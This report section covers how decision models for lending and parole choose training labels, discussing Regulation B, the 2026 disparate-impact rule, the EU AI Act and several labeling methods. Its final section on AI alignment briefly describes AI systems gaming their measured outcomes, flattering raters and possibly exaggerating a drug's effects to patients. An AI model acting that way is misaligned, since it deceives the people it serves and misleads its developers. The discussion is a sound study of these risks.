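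### What Regulation B implies about labels

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements it, sets conditions for calling a scoring system "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve's parallel version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), has four:

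- The data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable period beforehand.
- The purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses from bad debt.
- The builder develops and validates the system with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

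The definition doesn't mention labels, but it fits repayment much better than past approvals, which show only whom underwriters thought creditworthy. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, suggests that a lender revalidate by checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores. A model trained on decisions could pass that check, but the lender would need to collect outcomes to run it. The definition also refers to applicants, while repayment records cover only borrowers, and it gives no method for filling that gap.

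Falling outside the definition mainly limits how a system may use age. According to the commentary, a system that meets the criteria may use age as a predictive factor. Any other system counts as "judgmental" and may consider age only in assessing a relevant element of creditworthiness. A lender may therefore still train a model on underwriters' decisions, but it will then have trouble defending age as a feature. Neither kind of system may use race, which rules out the adjustment in the example of the teachers' letters.

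### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A neutral lending rule could break the law if it fell more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. In April 2025, an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changing Regulation B to match that November and issued the final rule in April 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the published record.

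The Bureau argues mainly from the Act's text. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and the Bureau finds no such wording in this Act. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will start taking race into account. Opponents answer that the Act's wording and history support disparate-impact claims. A 1976 Senate report says that courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and the Bureau accepts this as evidence but gives the text more weight. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

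A neutral criterion is still illegal if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. This exception does not appear to cover a model that learns a proxy for race from prejudiced underwriters' decisions without anyone intending it.

The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs. A decision model trained on approvals from older programs could keep applying a preference that the lender is no longer allowed to use.

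Enforcement changed before the rule took effect. In spring 2026, the Bureau told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

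Courts have the final word on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In 2015 the Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the new rule doesn't protect mortgage lenders from them. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organizations representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

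States can also apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court in September to strike down. The association argued that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that operates nationally therefore still has reason to test for disparate impact and to record why it chose its label.

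### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the model more directly. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for likely biases and gaps, and to state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. For a lender, that means explaining why "90 days late within 24 months" or "approved by an underwriter" is a reasonable stand-in for creditworthiness. In limited circumstances, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which makes it easier to compare groups.

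Other articles require automatic logs and human oversight, and lenders must assess the effect of such a system on fundamental rights before using it. The Act doesn't specify whether to use calibration or equal error rates, so a provider must defend its own choice.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a lender planning its compliance should use the date in the amended legislation.

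## Combining human judgment with outcomes

A parole board may refuse a low-risk applicant because it thinks the person hasn't been punished for long enough. This is a legitimate aim, but records of later arrests don't capture it. Outcome data can also leave out a victim's wishes, or a lender's willingness to help a customer through a hard year. Remorse is partly captured, because it is a sign of lower risk and later arrests would reveal that, but it is also a reason for mercy, which arrest records don't measure.

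### A decision with two aims

Suppose a board can release 50 of 100 applicants and wants to do as little harm as possible by two standards:

cost of a release = h × r + w × d

Here r is the chance of a new arrest and h is how bad an arrest would be. The years of deserved punishment that release would cut short are d, and w is how much each of those years matters. In this invented example, an arrest costs 100 points and a year of unserved punishment costs 5:

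| Applicants (25 of each) | r | d | Cost per release | Board | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crime, much of the punishment left | 4% | 6 | 34 | Refuses | Releases |
| Serious crime, punishment nearly served | 12% | 1 | 17 | Releases | Releases |
| Burglary, punishment served | 28% | 0 | 28 | Releases | Refuses |
| Burglary, some punishment left | 40% | 2 | 50 | Refuses | Refuses |

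Police later arrest 10 of the 50 people the board releases, but would arrest only 4 of the 50 the model would release. A study that compared only arrests would find that the model cuts them by 60% without keeping anyone extra in prison. But the board knows every risk exactly, and its releases cut short only 25 years of deserved punishment, while the model's would cut short 175. The total loss is therefore 1,125 points for the board and 1,275 for the model.

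Which set of releases is better depends on w, the weight given to a year of punishment. The two sets are equally good when a year of punishment counts as much as a four-point rise in the chance of arrest. When it counts for less, the model's choices are better.

A board can also use an omitted payoff as an excuse, since arrest records can't be used to disprove a claim about what someone deserves. Working out w also helps check for such excuses. If a board's refusals make sense only when one year of punishment outweighs a 50-percentage-point rise in the chance of arrest, its members can say whether they believe that. If w is higher for Black applicants than for white applicants who committed the same crime, the board is applying a double standard.

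*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, discusses the omitted payoff problem in comparisons of people with algorithms. Much of the research it covers avoids the problem by using laboratory experiments, in which members of the public see the same facts as the algorithm and earn money for accurate forecasts. These participants have no reason to pursue any aim except accuracy, so we can learn little from the results about a judge who has several aims. The New York bail study reduced the problem by focusing on a decision for which the law recognized only one aim.

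Counting needless harshness as well as bad outcomes can change whether human decisions or algorithmic recommendations look better. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) counts both in a pretrial experiment that compares a judge's decisions with the recommendations of a risk-scoring system. The judge's decisions were better unless a bad outcome was weighted much more heavily than needless harshness. This held whether or not the judge had seen the scores. A study that counted only bad outcomes would have tended to favor the system's harsher recommendations. The comparison still leaves out what defendants deserve, because it treats a decision as needlessly harsh whenever a milder one would have been safe.

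### Describing facts and judging violations

If a label leaves out part of a judgment, a builder might try to rebuild the judgment from facts. People would record whether a prisoner broke prison rules or blamed the victim, and software would apply the parole board's policy to their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same results as asking people for the judgment directly.

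They invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 people recruited online labeled each one in each of two conditions:

- In the descriptive condition, people did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any of them was.
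- In the normative condition, people read the code and said whether the item violated it. They then picked the features that justified their answer.

Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives an example in which an annotator notes only that a photo shows a short skirt, and researchers then label it a violation.

The descriptive labels were harsher for all four codes. The share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Part of the gap could have come from how the researchers combined the answers, since one mistaken "yes" out of three was enough for a violation. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they were only describing. Telling them what the descriptions were for, such as deciding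 whether clothes suit an office, did not remove the difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of new items. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations for every code. Accuracy fell as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For online comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with about 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

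This is probably because people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could count against somebody. The experiment doesn't show that they are right to do so. The test treats direct judgments as correct, which favors the models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to start with the judgment.

The harshness may not carry over to parole. In the New York parole study, the human decisions were the harsh ones. Arrest labels also differ from people's descriptions of photos, and members of the public judging pictures of dogs and lunches have little in common with a parole board that has read the file on a murder case.

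The experiment is more relevant to software that reads parole hearings, such as the Recon team's. If one of its questions were whether the candidate played down the crime, annotators who didn't know that a "yes" could mean years in prison might answer "yes" too readily. A builder can check for this by having a second group, who know the consequences, label the same transcripts.

### Using decisions where experts agree

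Another approach keeps both labels and chooses between them case by case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use the experts' decision where experts consistently agree and the recorded outcome everywhere else. For a lender, the steps would be:

1. Train a model on past decisions to estimate the chance that an underwriter would approve each application.
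2. Pick out the applications where that chance is below 5% or above 95% and the actual decision was the expected one.
3. Check that the agreement involves many underwriters. The model may be confident only because one person handled all the files of a certain kind. To find out, estimate how each prediction would change if one underwriter's files counted slightly more, and drop the cases where a few people have most of the influence or where underwriters pull in different directions.
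4. Give the remaining cases the decision as their label, and give all other cases the repayment outcome.
5. Train the final model on this mixed label.

The builder can also use only one kind of decision. A lender might use only the consistent refusals as labels, because borrowers whom everyone would approve already have repayment records, and replacing those records with the approvals would label real defaults as good loans.

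The method assumes that, in the cases it picks out for expert agreement, the decision matches the real goal at least as often as the recorded outcome does. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that, if so, the mixed label is at least as close to the goal overall as the outcome label, because the two are identical in all other cases. Suppose experts agree on 30% of cases, and that in those cases the outcome label is wrong 20% of the time and the decision 5%. In the other 70%, the outcome label is wrong 15% of the time. The total error is then 16.5% with outcomes alone (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 15%) and 12% with the mixed label. A lender can't measure the 20% or the 5%, because its files don't record the real goal.

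De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on emergency-room records, using 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. The outcome label was hospitalization, but the real goal also included patients in severe pain or over 65. These are the AUCs, measured against the real goal:

| What the simulated experts do | Outcome label | Decision label | Mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
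| Guess about one kind of patient, judge the rest well | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The mixed label did well in the first row partly because the researchers made the experts very good at recognizing the patients whom the outcome label missed. More surprisingly, in the middle rows, even a prejudice that all the experts shared did little harm, because it didn't make their decisions predictable enough to pass the 95% test. In the last row, the prejudice did make their decisions predictable enough, so the method copied it into the labels.

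In real institutions, a written rule can produce the last row without any collusion, because it makes decisions perfectly consistent. This method would have treated Earnest's old automatic refusals based on immigration status as expert consensus. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), an earlier version that used consistent decisions only to fill in missing outcomes, mentions defendants whom the law makes ineligible for bail. All judges detain them, but that is no evidence that they would have missed court.

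A builder can look for warning signs by comparing how often the mixed model and the outcome model select members of each group. In the simulations, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points in the failed case and by 10 to 21 points in the other cases with biased experts. A large shift needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove bias, because a better label should sometimes change who is selected.

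The researchers tested the method on real decisions using 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014 to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome label recorded whether the child was removed from home within two years, but many children at risk need help without needing to be removed. The researchers therefore held back two other records for testing: whether the investigator confirmed the report and whether the family was offered services.

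A model trained on the call workers' decisions was much better than the outcome model at finding confirmed reports and families who were offered services, but much worse at finding children who were later removed. The mixed model was considerably better than the outcome model at finding confirmed reports and families offered services, and about as good at finding removals. Mixing the labels made little difference to the racial makeup of the calls ranked in the top quarter: 50% involved a Black child under the mixed model, compared with 49% under the outcome model and 52% under the decision model.

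This is good evidence that the call workers knew something that was missing from the removal record. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the two held-back records also reflect decisions by social workers, who may share the call workers' assumptions. All three records also exist only for calls that somebody chose to investigate.

For parole, the 95% test can fail simply because refusals are so common. South Carolina's board refuses nearly everyone, so a model with no information about the applicants could predict refusal with 96% confidence. Nearly every refusal could then count as expert agreement, and the mixed label would be little more than a decision label. Even where the method works, a bad score might mean either that the applicant is dangerous or that boards always refuse people who committed that crime, so it would be misleading to read it as a forecast of arrest.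 De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this confusion by giving no score where experts agree and leaving those cases to people.

### Limiting a decision model to stated criteria

When no usable outcome exists, a builder can still limit what a decision model can copy. Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and Isley and colleagues treated those scores as the truth. They then added a bias of known size by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each. They trained models on the altered scores.

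Models usually receive essays and letters as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and they contain a lot of information, including applicants' gender. A model predicted gender from them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues, the AUC was still 0.81.

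The alternative, rubric embeddings, takes three steps:

1. Staff and researchers list what reviewers are supposed to consider. The final list had 396 features, including grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector and how strongly a referee recommends the applicant.
2. A language model reads each application and fills in the list.
3. The builder trains a model to predict past scores from the list alone.

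Gender was hard to guess from the list, with an AUC of 0.62. To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar details, and compared the two scores. In their setup, training on the altered labels adds this much to the gap:

added bias = 2b × g

Here g is how much the switch changes the estimated chance that the applicant is a man. For ordinary embeddings, g was 0.91, so a bias of one point in each direction adds about 1.8 points to the gap between two otherwise identical applications. If the switch doesn't affect the features, g is zero and the model can't inherit this kind of bias.

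The test confirmed this. When b reached 2.5, admitting the top 20% by the ordinary model's scores admitted almost no women. The rubric model showed almost no bias at any level of b, and the classes it chose were the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. The ordinary model predicted the altered scores better, and those are the only scores a real admissions office would have, so an office that chose its model by agreement rate would have picked the biased one.

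The setup suits the method in two ways. The added bias depended only on gender, and the researchers based the rubric on the officers' scoring guide, so the list covers nearly everything that determined the "true" scores. The method does worse when the bias concerns something on the list. The researchers also tried a bias in favor of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The male and female versions of an application still got equal scores, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because degree subject is a legitimate feature and the model learned to overvalue it.

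That is the more likely problem in parole. Criminal history and prison discipline belong on any board's list, but both can reflect how closely officials watched someone. A rubric would stop a model from picking up an accent or a neighborhood from the transcript, but not from giving an old drug conviction the same excessive weight the board did. A lender, by contrast, can compare each weight with repayment. If underwriters heavily penalize a short job history but such borrowers repay as well as others with similar records, the lender can reduce the penalty.

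### Predicting the outcome and writing down the other aims

A board or lender can state its other aims instead of having the model learn them from past decisions. The model then predicts one outcome, and written rules cover everything else. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) describes a mathematical model of this type, designed to maximize total benefit while also giving weight to the position of the worst-off. Other researchers later applied it to kidney exchanges. The federal parole table worked in a similar way, although its time ranges came from past decisions.

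In the example of 100 parole applicants, the board could rule that nobody leaves with more than two years of deserved punishment still to serve. That excludes the 25 people with six years left. Releasing the 50 lowest-risk people among the rest reproduces the board's own choices exactly, so the rule replaces w and nobody has to choose a value for it. Someone who thinks two years is too strict can argue about the limit without disputing the forecast.

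A lender can calculate the cost of leniency in the same way. Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which breaks even at a default risk of about 14.3%, decides to accept a risk of up to 18% when a documented illness caused the applicant's late payments. The expected loss on each of these loans is then at most $260. Exceptions that an underwriter makes privately out of sympathy might cost more or less, and nobody would know who received them.

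This approach assumes that people can write down what they care about. They will forget some things, which remain omitted payoffs. Other things, such as remorse, don't fit into a rule. If a board required a written apology as proof of remorse, every applicant would write one. Prior convictions can count twice, once in the forecast and again in a rule about seriousness. A rule also leaves no room for the benefit of the doubt that people gave in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. Louisiana's low-risk requirement shows how much harm a rigid rule can do. Allowing exceptions with written reasons, as the federal board did, reduces this problem and produces a record of what the rules left out.

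### The same dispute in AI alignment

Researchers who try to make AI systems act as people want face a similar choice. Kim and colleagues give honesty as an example. A machine can be made as honest as the average person, or always honest apart from a few well-known exceptions.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues against training AI to match observed human behavior. The people observed may not represent everyone, the data omit facts that influenced their choices, and people's preferences change as they use the AI. More data of the same kind doesn't fix these problems. People also break rules they accept on reflection, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Rodemann and colleagues would rather train AI on explicit principles, or correct it after training.

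Their own test supports a narrower point. They generated text from the same language model in two ways. One method produced text statistically closer to human writing, but 66% of human evaluators found the other method's text more coherent. This counts against copying what people write, but the evidence still consists of human preferences. They also note that a Go program trained without human games beat one trained on them. Go is an unusually easy case because winning is the only goal and every game has a recorded result.

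In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI developers should optimize for outcomes instead of approval. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters tend to reward agreement and confident language. On this view, developers should judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds, and medical advice by whether the patient recovers.

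An AI system can improve its measured results without achieving what its developers wanted, just as a lender judged on 90-day defaults can grant a payment holiday on day 89. Kazeev and Phan accept that this is a real risk, but argue that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". They add that fixing the measure in advance and checking the steps as well as the result can narrow the gap between the measure and the goal. Their argument works better for outcomes such as a patient's recovery than for records such as arrests, which depend on what officials notice and write down.

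Even a perfectly measured outcome can reward bad behavior. An AI system judged only on patients' health might learn to exaggerate how well a drug works, because hopeful patients are more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan therefore require the system to be honest, however much a lie would improve the result.
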